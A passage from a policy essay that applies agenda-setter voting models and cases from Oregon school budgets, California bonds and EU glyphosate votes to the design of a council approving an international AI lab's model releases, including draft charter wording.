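Romer and colleagues' own data came from 544 districts in New York State in 1975–76, where the fallback was much gentler. If voters rejected the budget, the district could adopt a "contingency" budget that still paid teachers and other ordinary expenses, though it might have to cut things like school sports. Sixty districts adopted one, and their spending was not noticeably different from that of other districts. In large districts, the average yes vote was close to 50%, which Romer and colleagues attributed mostly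 to greater disagreement among voters there, rather than to officials asking for as much as they could get. They also couldn't measure the fallback in districts that never used it, so the New York data are only indirect evidence.

A change in Oregon's rules provides more convincing evidence. Between 1976 and 1987, voters forced schools to close nine times, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oregon tackles school-funding reform*. On 19 May 1987, Oregonians approved a "safety net" by 56% to 44%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon 1987 ballot measures*. After that, a district that lost a vote could keep collecting the amount of tax that voters had last approved.

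Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used this change to test the model again in *The twilight of the setter*. They found that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is better evidence than a comparison between districts with different histories, because the rule itself changed. Other things in Oregon may have changed over the same years, so the safety net may not be the only cause.

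The safety net also caused trouble. In its first autumn, 37 of the state's 304 districts, with about 15% of public-school students, were relying on it, and critics were calling it a "safety noose". Officials could no longer threaten to close the schools, but they could still choose what to cut. The Hillsboro district began the school year without buses, which parents called blackmail. Two weeks later voters rejected a $2.5 million levy anyway, and the district cut 50 teachers and all its sports.

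Mathis (1989) reported in *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week* that the number of districts on the safety net had risen to 48 by May 1989. One of them, Josephine County, had $800,000 less than it had two years earlier and had laid off 65 employees. The safety net held funding at its old level while costs kept rising, so the fallback got worse every year.

A lab could easily repeat this mistake. If the charter keeps the previous version of a model in service after a failed vote, the fallback will look generous at first. Two years later the old version may be worth very little, and management will have regained most of its threat. It would be better to define the fallback by who gets access than by which version they get.

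The Oregon effect should carry over to a council more reliably in direction than in size, because a closed school hurts families immediately and obviously, while a government that goes without a new model may be able to buy a similar one from a company.

### When neither side has enough votes

An Oregon budget either passed or failed, but on a council with weighted votes and abstentions, a request can have too few votes in favor to be approved and too few against to be rejected. The charter needs a rule for that case.

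The EU faces this problem when it approves pesticides. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a regulation, and a committee of member-state representatives votes on it. Both approval and rejection need a qualified majority, which is at least 15 countries representing 65% of the EU's population, according to Agence Europe's *Reauthorisation of glyphosate, EU countries invited to vote again in November*. If neither side gets one, the draft can go to an appeal committee, where the countries vote again. If that vote is also inconclusive, the decision returns to the Commission.

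The weedkiller glyphosate went through this process repeatedly:

| Date | Vote | Result | What the Commission did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 November 2022 | Appeal committee, on a one-year extension | No qualified majority either way | Extended approval to 15 December 2023 |
| 13 October 2023 | Standing committee, on a ten-year renewal | No qualified majority either way | Sent the draft to the appeal committee |
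| 16 November 2023 | Appeal committee, on the same renewal | No qualified majority either way | Renewed approval to 15 December 2033 |

Agence Europe's *European Commission will extend authorisation of glyphosate for one year* reports the 2022 result. Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023) lists Denmark, Spain, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Poland, Sweden and Portugal among the countries in favour in the final vote. Austria, Croatia and Luxembourg voted against. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium abstained. More than half of the EU's people live in those five countries, so neither side could have reached 65% of the population.

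The existing approval was about to expire, and the Commission was legally obliged to decide before it did, according to questions and answers published by EUbusiness. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/2660* (2023) states that neither committee had delivered an opinion. The Commission adopted its own proposal on 28 November, so the setter's draft was in effect the fallback.

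This gave the Commission little reason to compromise. Agence Europe's *European Commission to authorise glyphosate for a further 10 years* reports that the November draft was identical to the one that had failed in October. The governments had little reason to commit themselves either. One that didn't want to be seen approving or banning glyphosate could abstain and let the Commission take the blame.

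The Commission's discretion was limited. It relied on an assessment by the EU's food safety agency, and the regulation limits doses and bans spraying to dry crops before harvest. Member states can also still restrict glyphosate products on their own territory, as the University of Reading pointed out. A lab's members would have less such protection. A government could block a hosted service at home, but it couldn't do much about weights that anyone can download.

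The one-year extension shows that delay can have its own fallback. The safety agency's review was late for reasons outside the applicant's control, and in such cases EU law requires the Commission to extend the existing approval. *Aurelia Stiftung v Commission* (2025), an EU court judgment, describes an earlier extension that was to last until 31 December 2017 at the latest while another agency finished its opinion. Whoever prefers the existing arrangement gains from a slow review under a rule like this.

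Genetically modified crops have produced the same deadlock more regularly. In a 2015 review of the system, the Commission acknowledged that it had authorised these products without a supporting opinion from the member states' committees ever since the current law came into force, so a procedure meant for exceptional cases had become the norm.

EU fiscal rules go further and make adoption the default. Under Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011, when the Commission recommends a fine on a eurozone country for breaking the deficit rules, the recommendation takes effect unless a qualified majority of governments rejects it within ten days. This was meant to make it harder for governments to protect one another. The rule strengthens the Commission whether it wants to be strict or lenient. In July 2016, the Commission recommended fines of zero for Spain and Portugal, and the recommendation stood.

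In the nine-member example, suppose the council needs six votes to approve or to reject a request, and that rejection means a 0. If a request without six yes votes fails, management needs the vote of the member at 3 and can get no more than a 6. If management may go ahead whenever the council fails to reject, it only has to keep the opposition below six votes. The four members at 5 and above prefer a 9 to a 0, which leaves at most five to oppose it, so management requests its ideal of 9 and gets it. An abstention works like a no vote under the first rule and like a yes vote under the second.

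A rule that adopts proposed releases unless they are rejected gives management a great deal of power. This rule makes more sense for emergency suspensions, where waiting for six governments to agree could be dangerous and the lab can restore access later.

### Model wording

Oregon put its safety net in Section 11a of the state constitution and left the details to the legislature, so the school boards that drafted the budgets did not control the fallback. A lab could similarly put its fallback in its charter and leave only the technical definitions to a safety framework. Square brackets in the wording below mark choices for the founders. The access in paragraph 2 is a 3 on the release scale and should be somewhat less than the median member is likely to want.

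> **Failed deployment requests**
>
> 1. A deployment request fails unless it receives the required number of yes votes within [60] days of reaching the council. Abstentions and absences do not count as yes votes.
> 2. If a request to release a new model fails, the lab shall give [vetted universities and public agencies in member states] hosted access to that model under the safety framework. Nobody else outside the lab may use it.
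> 3. If [the independent safety panel] finds that a model has passed danger level [N] in the safety framework, paragraph 2 does not apply. After a failed request, nobody outside the lab may use that model except [government safety testers].
> 4. If a request to widen an existing release fails, that release continues on its current terms until it expires. If a request to renew a release fails, the lab shall reduce access to the level in paragraph 2 within [90] days. A renewal request may not also widen the release.
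> 5. Management may not withhold, delay or degrade the access that this article requires, except under paragraph 6.
> 6. Management may suspend any release at once if it finds a serious danger. The suspension stands unless the council rejects it by [a majority of all members] within [14] days.
> 7. Management may not carry out any part of a failed request beyond the access that this article requires.
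> 8. Only the member states may change this article, through the charter's amendment procedure.

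## Setting the voting threshold

The model wording does not specify how many yes votes a request needs. With five votes required on the nine-member council, the forecast was a release at 8. Founders who think that is too wide could require more votes. Whether this helps depends mostly on the fallback, but also on how evenly members share voting power and how well management can predict their votes.

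### The pivotal member at each threshold

Counting down the sorted list of members' limits finds the pivotal member at any threshold. With a fallback of 0, the results are:

| Votes needed | Ideal point of the pivotal member | Management's request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 2 |

All of these requests pass with exactly the votes they need. Management knows the members' limits, so it asks for less when the threshold is higher. The threshold changes what the requests contain but not how often they pass, so a council that approves everything could have a very lax rule or a very strict one.

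Each extra vote required lowers management's request by twice the distance between the ideal points of the old and new pivotal members. Going from five votes to six moves the deciding vote from the member at 4 to the member at 3, so management loses two steps. Going from six to seven moves it only to the member at 2.5, so management loses one. The percentage in the charter is a poor guide to this effect, so founders need to know how far apart the more cautious members are.

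The request also depends on what the drafter wants. A management that prefers 6 would request 6 whether it needed five votes or six, and a drafter that prefers 4 would request 4 under any rule requiring five to eight votes.

In this example, requiring eight votes cancels the drafter's advantage. The release is then 4, which is what the median member wants and what open competition would produce. A majority of the council would prefer it to the result of any other rule in the table. But founders can't rely on finding the right threshold in advance, because it depends on the fallback. With a fallback of 2, requiring six votes would produce a release of 4, and with a fallback of 3, no threshold would.

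### When a threshold shapes requests and when it blocks them

The next table repeats the calculation for four fallbacks. "Blocked" means that no release wider than the fallback can pass.

| Votes needed | Fallback 0 | Fallback 1 | Fallback 2 | Fallback 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Blocked |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Blocked |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 9 | 2 | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

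If the pivotal member wants a wider release than the fallback, the voting threshold affects what proposers request. Otherwise, that member has no reason to accept any widening, and the threshold blocks it.

This complicates the earlier advice about fallbacks. Guaranteed access at 3 restrains management under simple majority, but if the founders also require six votes, the lab can never go beyond 3. The guarantee should then be below what the pivotal member, rather than the median member, is likely to want, perhaps 1 or 2.

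The founders may well disagree about whether to accept the block. With a fallback of 3, requiring five votes leads to a release at 5, and requiring six leads to a release at 3. The four members above 4 prefer the release at 5, the four below 4 prefer the release at 3, and the member at 4 is indifferent.

A high threshold can also keep a release in place after most members have come to regret it. Suppose a service continues at its current level unless six of nine members vote to change it. At least six members want a wider service only if the current level is below 3, and at least six want a narrower one only if it is above 5, so any level from 3 to 5 stays as it is. Requiring all nine votes widens this range to 1 through 8. A charter that requires many votes to approve a release should therefore require fewer to cut one back.

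The same threshold can shape requests for one model and block them for another. In the earlier case of a model that is good at designing pathogens, four members want no release. With a fallback of 0, a simple majority could still approve a 2, but a six-vote rule would prevent any release, which many founders would be happy with.

### Failed requests under a higher bar

So far management has known every member's limit. Suppose instead there is a 70% chance that the members have their usual ideal points and a 30% chance that late news has made each of them one step more cautious. The fallback is 0, and management values each step on the scale equally.

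Under simple majority, management requests 6, which passes in both cases, because gambling on 8 would yield an average of only 5.6. If it needs six votes, the safe request is only 4, while a request for 6 yields an average of 4.2, so management gambles on 6. Raising the threshold therefore leaves the request unchanged but makes it fail three times in ten. Since 4.2 is barely more than 4, a slightly more cautious director would ask for 4. But a higher threshold generally shrinks the safe request, so management gives up less by gambling.

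California offers a real test. Until 2000, school districts there needed two-thirds of the vote to borrow money for buildings. In November of that year voters approved Proposition 39, which cut the requirement to 55% for school and community college districts but not for cities and counties. Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, added a variable threshold and uncertain voters to Romer and Rosenthal's setter model. They predicted that a lower threshold would lead officials to ask for more, win a smaller share of the vote and still succeed more often. They then compared the two groups of governments between 1995 and 2016:

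- Districts were no more likely than before to propose a bond, but the amount they proposed rose by 59%, or $48 per resident.
- The share of yes votes fell by 7 to 8 percentage points, less than the 11.7-point cut in the requirement.
- The amount that voters approved more than doubled.

In the model, officials use their new freedom partly to make a bigger proposal and partly to improve their chance of winning. Murphy and Paluch report simpler figures that fit this account in *LAUSD Measure EE and the Parcel Tax Vote Threshold*. The median school bond rose from $20 million to $45 million after the change, and the share that passed rose from 62% in the five years before to 79% in the five years after.

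The old two-thirds rule had therefore both shaped bond proposals and blocked some of them. Bonds under the 55% rule also had to go to a vote at a regular election and stay within a cap on the tax rate, so the threshold wasn't the only change. As with the Oregon votes, proposals should fail less often on a small council that management can consult first.

### Weighted votes and the Forethought plan

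When members have different numbers of votes, the ranking works as before, but you add up votes instead of counting members. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the running total to the threshold.

In Forethought's plan, votes are proportional to equity, and a deployment needs two-thirds of the vote. The United States holds 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders hold 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries in good standing, meaning those that refrain from training their own frontier models, and the remaining 23% is for sale to other countries and to companies.

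The United States can block any deployment alone, and it could do so under a simple majority too, since the rest of the world has only 48%. Under the two-thirds rule, however, it needs another 14.7 percentage points from partners to pass a request. The other eight founders together would bring it to 67%, a third of a point more than it needs. If they hold equal shares and one refuses, the total falls to about 65%, and the United States has to look for votes outside the founding group.

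This arithmetic treats every share of equity as a vote, but Forethought gives companies no votes. It also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the equity set aside for non-members in good standing may carry no votes either. If nobody votes those shares, the charter has to specify whether they still count toward the total.

| Equity counted in the total | US share of the vote | Extra points the US needs for two-thirds |
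|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | None |
| The founders' equity only | 77.6% | None |

If 78 or fewer points of equity carry votes, the United States can approve a deployment alone. That could easily happen in the early years, before other countries have bought in, or later if companies buy most of the shares for sale. To prevent it, a charter could define the threshold as two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting and unsold shares.

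Forethought's summary of the plan includes a second safeguard, which is that major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine countries regardless of their size. The draft treaty in the appendix leaves out this safeguard and requires only two-thirds of the vote.

The head count means the United States needs the support of five other founders for every deployment. It also lets any four founders block a deployment, even if they hold only a few percent of the equity. Without it, the United States could ignore the other founders whenever it got 14.7 points elsewhere or the total shrank enough for it to win alone.

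For example, suppose the nine founders have the ideal points of the nine-member example, the fallback is 0 and only the founders' equity counts. If the United States is the member at 7, it can pass anything by itself and would accept even open weights, so management requests its own ideal of 9. If a head count is also required, the member at 3 has the deciding vote and management can request only 6. If the United States is instead the cautious member at 2, its veto limits the release to 4 with or without the head count. Under a double threshold, management can get no more than the stricter of the two tests allows.

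Existing organisations use several versions of this idea. The EU's qualified majority, which counts both countries and population, is one. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, describes two others:

- The International Monetary Fund requires 85% of the vote for amendments and changes to members' quotas. Any member with more than 15% can block, and only the United States has that much.
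- The council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, needs two-thirds of its members and a majority in each of several groups of states for substantive decisions.

Intelsat, the model for Forethought's plan, used a different formula in its early years. For certain important decisions, the 1964 agreement (text from the Supreme Court E-Library of the Philippines) required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's own votes by at least 12.5. This gave the United States a veto but ensured that it could never act alone, however the shares changed. In Forethought's plan, such a rule would avoid having to decide what to count in the total.

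According to Forethought, the margin in the Intelsat rule fell from 12.5 to 8.5 after 60 days, and the United States could reach the lower figure without any European support. This was a weakness, because a member that wants a decision badly enough can wait for the threshold to drop.

### Why unanimity can help the voters

In the nine-member example, a stricter rule narrows the release because members want different things. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (Bond and Eraslan, 2010) gives another reason, which applies even when voters want the same thing but have different evidence about whether the proposal is good.

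Earlier theorists had studied such voters with a fixed proposal and concluded that unanimity was the worst rule. A vote matters only if it decides the outcome, and under unanimity a member's yes does that only if everyone else votes yes. If the others are voting on their evidence, their support suggests that the evidence is good, so a member with worrying information may set it aside and vote yes. The group then approves proposals that it would reject if its members pooled what they knew. It also rejects some that the combined evidence would support. With a majority rule and many voters, the errors largely cancel out.

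In Bond and Eraslan's model, the proposer takes the voting rule into account when drafting the offer. In their example, an indebted firm offers its creditors a share of its future cash flow, which is equally likely to be $100 or $200. If the creditors refuse, they liquidate the firm and collect $100, and the debtor is left with some other opportunity worth *V*. If they accept, the debtor keeps the rest and continues to run the firm, which is worth $120 to the debtor.

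Under majority rule, the creditors vote as if they knew the true cash flow. The debtor can offer half, which the creditors accept only if the firm is worth $200, or offer everything, which they always accept. Offering half gives the debtor 110 + *V*/2 on average, and offering everything gives 120, so the debtor offers half whenever *V* is above 20.

Under unanimity, an offer of half would almost always fail, but the creditors would always accept three-quarters. Even the creditor with the worst possible evidence thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the firm is worth $200, so three-quarters is worth $100 to them on average, the same as liquidation.

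| Rule | Offer | When creditors accept | Creditors' average | Debtor's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, *V* above 20 | Half | If the firm is worth $200 | $100 | $110 + *V*/2 |
| Majority, *V* below 20 | Everything | Always | $150 | $120 |
| Unanimity | Three-quarters | Always | $112.50 | $157.50 |

The creditors make a mistake under unanimity when they accept $75 from a firm that turns out to be worth $100. But if *V* is above 20, they still do better on average than under majority rule, because the debtor has to make a better offer. If *V* is between 20 and 95, the debtor also prefers unanimity, since a moderate offer is now certain to succeed.

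For a lab, a better offer could mean stricter safeguards. Under majority rule, management might propose a release with light safeguards, knowing it would pass if the members' evidence about misuse were reassuring, and accept the risk that it won't be. If one worried government could block the release, management would have a reason to include stricter safeguards from the start.

Bond and Eraslan need several conditions for this result, and a council of governments meets only some of them.

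- **The proposer can live with a refusal.** A debtor who is desperate for a deal offers everything under majority rule, and unanimity then costs the creditors money. A management that keeps some access for universities after a failed vote is less desperate than one whose model stays locked away, so a better fallback makes it more likely that unanimity helps the council.
- **The voters want nearly the same thing.** When their interests differ a lot, unanimous agreement is very hard to reach. Governments might come close to a common interest on whether thieves could steal the weights, but hardly on which countries' companies should get access first.
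- **The voters don't share their evidence before voting.** Creditors who compared notes would stop making the mistakes that force the debtor to offer more. Council members will talk to each other, and for safety reasons they should.
- **There are many voters.** This matters less than it might seem, because simulations with ten voters often came close to the result for a very large group.

The third condition is the hardest for a council to meet, so Bond and Eraslan's result is a stronger reason to consider unanimity than to adopt it. Laboratory experiments comparing the two rules, discussed later, are a more direct guide to how small groups behave.

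In *The informational role of supermajorities* (Henry, 2008), supermajorities are coalitions larger than the voting rule requires. The setter can offer different voters different benefits, and because the voters hold private information, winning over more of them than necessary can require smaller total benefits. Management may therefore sometimes aim for seven votes when it needs only five, but this doesn't show that a charter should require more votes. Henry also finds that a strategic setter can lead the group to worse decisions.

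### What a high bar costs

*An overview of some international organisations*, drawing on the legal scholars Posner and Sykes, describes the choice as a trade-off. A higher threshold makes decisions harder to reach, but it leaves fewer states at risk of being outvoted. States join more readily when they can't be outvoted, and they comply better with what they have agreed to. That matters for a lab whose members could block a service at home or stop paying. But when decisions fail to pass, everyone who would have gained from them loses out.

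California's school bonds show how large those losses can be. Boyson and Liu (2024) found that bonds passed after the state lowered its two-thirds threshold raised test scores and home prices, and concluded that the old threshold had been too strict. Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer (2025), in *How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending*, used 7,511 bond votes in eight states to simulate what would have happened if California had kept the two-thirds rule. They estimate that school investment would have been substantially lower and student achievement would have grown 19% less.

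Biasi and colleagues also found the kind of conflict between officials and voters that makes founders want a high threshold. Officials preferred upgrades such as athletic facilities, while voters preferred more classrooms. But keeping the two-thirds rule would mostly have blocked projects, and would have changed the mix only slightly.

Milyo notes in *Comments on How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* that fire and parks districts borrow from the same taxpayers as school districts, which could affect the timing and size of school bonds in ways the data behind these estimates don't capture. A more important limit for a lab is that a government can't recall dangerous weights after approving their release, whereas a wasteful gymnasium only costs one district's taxpayers some money. The California results are therefore more relevant to hosted services than to open weights.

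#### Holdouts

A high threshold also encourages members to overstate their objections. Suppose the pivotal member under simple majority, the one at 4, says it will accept nothing wider than 4. Management can turn to the member at 3, which would accept a 6, so the threat can't push the release below 6. Under unanimity, management needs every member's vote. If the member at 1 says it will accept nothing wider than 1, and management believes it, the release falls from 2 to 1.

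The danger grows when several members do this at once. If the member at 8 declares that it will reject anything below 5 while the member at 1 insists on no more than 1, nothing can pass, although all nine would prefer a release at 1 to no release. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models such threats, which members may or may not be able to back out of. Under unanimity, the model always has an inefficient equilibrium. It has efficient equilibria only if the threats are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

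Governments can easily make such threats credible, because a minister who has promised parliament to vote no will find it embarrassing to vote yes. A member may not need to announce anything, however. Piazolo and Vanberg (2024) show that a voter can want a proposal to pass and still hesitate to vote yes, because doing so would reveal how little that voter will accept. Holding back a yes vote for this reason only helps the member if management can make another offer.

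#### Votes bought with concessions

Management can also leave the release as it is and offer members something in return for accepting it, such as computing time, jobs at a new data centre or early access for a country's companies.

With a fallback of 0, a release at 8 leaves the member at 3 five steps from its ideal, against three steps if the request fails. Management would have to offer something worth two steps to win its vote. The members at 2.5, 2 and 1 would need three, four and six. Adding these up gives the price of an 8 at each threshold:

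| Votes needed | Total concessions for a release at 8, in steps |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 |
| 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 |

If management can afford to pay for the votes it needs, raising the threshold moves some of the lab's resources to the most reluctant members and no longer narrows the release. The payments could exceed the total in the table, since members who would have voted yes anyway have a reason to pretend that they need paying. Under unanimity, all of them could try this.

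Some concessions improve the request, such as an extra identity check that addresses a real worry about misuse. To guard against concessions unrelated to the release, a charter could limit each request to the terms of one release and require management to tell the whole council about anything it has promised a member in return for a vote.

### Different thresholds for different releases

A lab can set different thresholds for different releases, since wrongly approving some does far more harm than wrongly approving others. The International Monetary Fund requires a 70% majority for investment decisions and 85% for changes to its quotas. Forethought applies the same two-thirds threshold to hosted deployments and releases of weights, although only hosted deployments can be undone.

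In the nine-member example, the charter could require five votes for releases up to 7 and eight votes for handing over weights, which starts at 8. With a fallback of 0, management can no longer get licensed weights approved, because the eighth vote would have to come from a member that accepts nothing wider than 4. Management instead proposes a public hosted service at 7 and wins by five votes to four.

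Management will draft its proposals as close as it can to the line between voting thresholds. "Major release" would be a poor test, because management could argue that almost any release was minor. It would be much harder to dispute whether anyone outside the lab receives a copy of the weights.

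## Choosing who may draft, amend and withdraw

So far management has written every request. A charter could let someone else draft them, and in the nine-member example, changing the drafter can move the release as far as any change in the threshold.

There are three possible drafters. Management would like a 9, a member state in the middle of the council would like a 4, and a safety board of outside experts would like a 2. The fallback is 0. Each drafter knows how the members will vote and works out its request as management did.

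| Votes needed | Management drafts (ideal 9) | Median member drafts (ideal 4) | Safety board drafts (ideal 2) | Gap between widest and narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If a request needs five of the nine votes, management gets licensed weights when it drafts the request, while the safety board gets a release only a little wider than government testing when it drafts. If the request needs all nine votes, every drafter gets a 2, so founders who insist on unanimity have little reason to argue about who drafts.

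The safety board gets a 2 at every threshold because even the most cautious member accepts a 2 when the alternative is no release. The council may be unhappy with this, since five of the nine members would prefer a 4 but can't get a vote on it while only the board can draft.

In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) explains why the gap closes. He defines a veto player as anyone who must agree before a policy can change. When there are many veto players, or they disagree strongly, few alternatives can replace the status quo, so whoever sets the agenda has little to choose from. If no change can pass, it makes no difference who sets the agenda. No change can pass in a council with guaranteed access at 3 and a six-vote rule.

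Raising the threshold may not immediately change the gap between two particular drafters. The median member and the safety board, for example, remain two steps apart until the threshold reaches nine.

Michael Munger, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, disputes the related claim that setters have more power the closer they are to the centre. In his view, this confuses power with the luck of having preferences that others share. He would measure a setter's power by how far it moves the outcome from where it would otherwise be. With five votes needed, open competition would produce a 4. By this measure, the median member has no power as a drafter, the safety board moves the release down by two steps, and management moves it up by four. Founders could safely give a great deal of authority to a drafter that stayed near the median, but they can't count on it staying there, because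 staff and governments change.

### Keeping a matter off the agenda

A drafter can also get its way by proposing nothing. Suppose a release of 8 is in force and continues until the council votes to change it. New evidence of misuse lowers every member's ideal point by 2, though not below 0, to 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Management doubts the evidence and keeps its ideal point at 9. All nine members now want a release below 8, but if only management may propose changes, they never vote on a cut.

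Denzau and Mackay gave an early formal account of gatekeeping in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983). In their model, a legislative committee decides whether a bill reaches the full chamber, which may then amend it. The committee predicts how the chamber would amend the bill, and sends it on only if it prefers the result to the existing law. Woodrow Wilson had called the committees of the US Congress "dim dungeons of silence" in 1885.

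In *Gatekeeping*, Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel compare a gatekeeper's right with an ordinary veto. A gatekeeper decides before the others have written anything, while a veto holder decides on a finished text. They conclude that the veto is Pareto superior, meaning that switching to it can make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

In the lab example, suppose the new evidence also moves management's preferred level from 9 to 6, and the council may amend proposals by simple majority. Management would now like a modest cut, but if it proposes one, the council will amend the release down to 2, the new median. That is four steps below what management wants, while the current release is only two steps above, so management proposes nothing and the lab stays at a level that nobody likes. If management had a veto instead, the council could propose 4.5. Management would accept, and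 both management and all nine members would be better off.

A veto doesn't help when management is still at 9, because management would block any cut. So for withdrawals, the charter should give management neither power.

Crombez and colleagues also surveyed government institutions and found that written gatekeeping rights are rare or don't exist, although political scientists routinely assume them. Gatekeeping can happen without a written right. *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping* (Thieme, 2021) found substantial evidence of it in US state legislatures, sometimes along party lines and sometimes not. A lab's founders could easily make management a gatekeeper by accident if they wrote that the council votes on requests from management and forgot to say how else a matter can reach the council.

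The simplest remedy is to let any member state propose that the lab restrict or end a release. Staff have the detailed knowledge of the model needed to draft a new release, but a proposal to restrict or end one mostly requires evidence of harm, which a government's police, hospitals or security services may have before the lab does. A mistaken suspension usually does less harm than a mistaken release, because the lab can restore the service. An expiry date would eventually force a vote, but a year is a long time to wait if people are already misusing the model.

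The member who drafts a withdrawal is also a setter, and has more power when most members dislike the existing release. In the example, a member at 0 could propose ending the release completely. Six members would prefer that to leaving it at 8 and a seventh would be indifferent, so the proposal would pass by seven votes to two, even though the median member wants a 2. The charter should therefore let other members amend proposals to withdraw. If they could amend freely by simple majority, the council would cut the release to 2.

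Votes to override a gatekeeper should arguably be slightly hard to call. Epstein (1997), in *An informational rationale for committee gatekeeping power*, concludes that overriding a gatekeeper should be somewhat difficult but not impossible. If calling a vote takes a member no effort, the rest of the council learns little when it calls one. Repeated votes would also worry hospitals and companies that depend on the service. A lab could ask for written grounds and a second member's support, but it should not require so many supporters that they become gatekeepers themselves.

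In the US House of Representatives, 218 members can sign a discharge petition to take a bill away from a committee that refuses to report it to the full House. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) point out that members rarely managed this, and that when they did, the bill almost never became law. They argue that members had little reason to force a bill past a committee because the committee could still block it later. When the House and Senate passed different versions of a bill, committee members helped negotiate the final text in a conference between the chambers, where they could kill or rewrite what they disliked.

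Because management carries out the council's decisions, it could also delay or weaken them. It could take months to close accounts, or interpret a restriction so narrowly that little changed. A withdrawal right therefore needs a deadline by which management must act.

Members may also hesitate to use the right. Shepsle and Weingast recall that when Senator James Buckley of New York tried to shrink a large public works bill, the only result was the removal of a project in New York. They think threats of such punishment work best when a committee regularly decides on benefits that many members want and can give or deny them to each member separately. A lab's computing time and early access to models fit that description fairly well. Fixed shares would make it harder for management to punish a government that had proposed a restriction.

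The wording could be short:

> **Restricting or ending a release.** Any member state may propose that the lab restrict, suspend or end a release. The proposal shall state its grounds [and have the support of one other member]. The council shall vote within [14] days. Members may offer amendments, which the council decides by simple majority with one vote per member. A proposal passes with the votes of [a majority of all members], however many votes the original release needed. Management may give its opinion but may not block or delay the vote, and shall carry out the decision within [7] days. If anyone outside the lab holds the weights under licence, the lab shall end the licence, supply no further copies and require the holder to delete existing ones.

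Paragraph 5 promises less than it seems to, since the lab has no sure way to recall weights.

### Letting the council amend requests

Under a closed rule, the council must accept or reject management's text as written, while an open rule lets members change it first. An amendment is a proposal made after someone else has raised the subject, so a right to amend is a partial right to draft.

Suppose a release needs two-thirds of the council, or six votes. Under a closed rule, management requests a 6. If a simple majority may amend the request, the five members at 4 or below change the 6 to a 4, and eight members then approve the 4 in the final vote. Management still makes the first proposal, but the number it chooses no longer affects the outcome.

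The result depends on how many votes an amendment needs:

| Votes needed to amend | Final release, with six votes needed to approve |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 7, 8 or 9 | 6 |

If an amendment needs six votes, management does best to request a 5, because only five members would want to cut it. If it needs seven or more, management can safely request a 6, since the members at 6, 7 and 8 won't support a cut.

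EU law-making works like the bottom row when the European Commission objects to an amendment. National governments can usually adopt a Commission proposal by qualified majority, but the EU treaties require unanimity to change it against the Commission's wishes. A coalition large enough to pass the 6 can't change it to a 4 unless every other government agrees.

Amendments also give the council somewhat less power if management can withdraw a request after the council has changed it. In the example, management wouldn't withdraw, because a 4 is still much better for it than a 0. But suppose a hosted service is already running at 5, and management asks to widen it to 7. If the council amends the request to 4, management can withdraw it and keep the 5. A charter could let management withdraw a request freely until the council adopts an amendment, and only with the council's consent after that.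 Management would still need its separate power to suspend a release if it discovered a danger.

The council may not need unlimited amendments. *A Theory of Competitive Partisan Lawmaking* (Krehbiel, Meirowitz and Wiseman, 2015) models a majority-party leader who writes a bill and can offer favours for votes. Allowing the minority leader a single amendment makes the outcome significantly more moderate. The same happens in the lab example if the most cautious member, at 1, may offer one alternative. If management requests a 6, this member can counter with 2.5, which five members prefer. Management does better to request a 4, which no alternative can beat. The right to make one counter-proposal therefore helps the median member even when someone far from the median holds it.

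#### The case for a closed rule

Thomas Brackett Reed, a nineteenth-century Speaker of the House, described a typical committee as "the eye, the ear, the hand, and very often the brain of the House" (quoted by Shepsle and Weingast). Gilligan and Krehbiel's *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987) uses this idea to defend the closed rule, which bars the full chamber from amending a committee's bill. Expertise takes effort to acquire, and a committee has less reason to make that effort if the chamber will use its findings to rewrite its bill. A closed rule lets the committee benefit from what it learns, and the chamber may be better off overall because the committee learns more.

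In a simple version for the lab, the median member wants a 2 if a new model is dangerous and a 6 if it is safe. The two cases are equally likely until management runs expensive tests, whose results everyone will see. Management always wants one step more than the median member.

Under an open rule, the tests would lead the council to choose exactly what the median member wants, which is one step short of management's ideal. Without tests, the council would choose the midpoint, 4, and management would miss its ideal by two steps on average, so testing would bring the outcome one step closer. Under a closed rule, management could use the results to request exactly what it wants, and testing would bring the outcome two steps closer.

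If running the tests is as bad for management as an outcome 1.5 steps further from its ideal, it runs them only under a closed rule. The median member then gains by giving up the right to amend, because the outcome is one step from its ideal, instead of an average of two steps under an open rule without tests.

The bargain fails if management's preferences are too extreme. Suppose it wants three steps more than the median member. If the tests show danger, it requests a 4, the most that a member at 2 will accept. If they show safety, it requests a 9. The median member ends up 2.5 steps from its ideal on average, and would have been better off amending an untested request.

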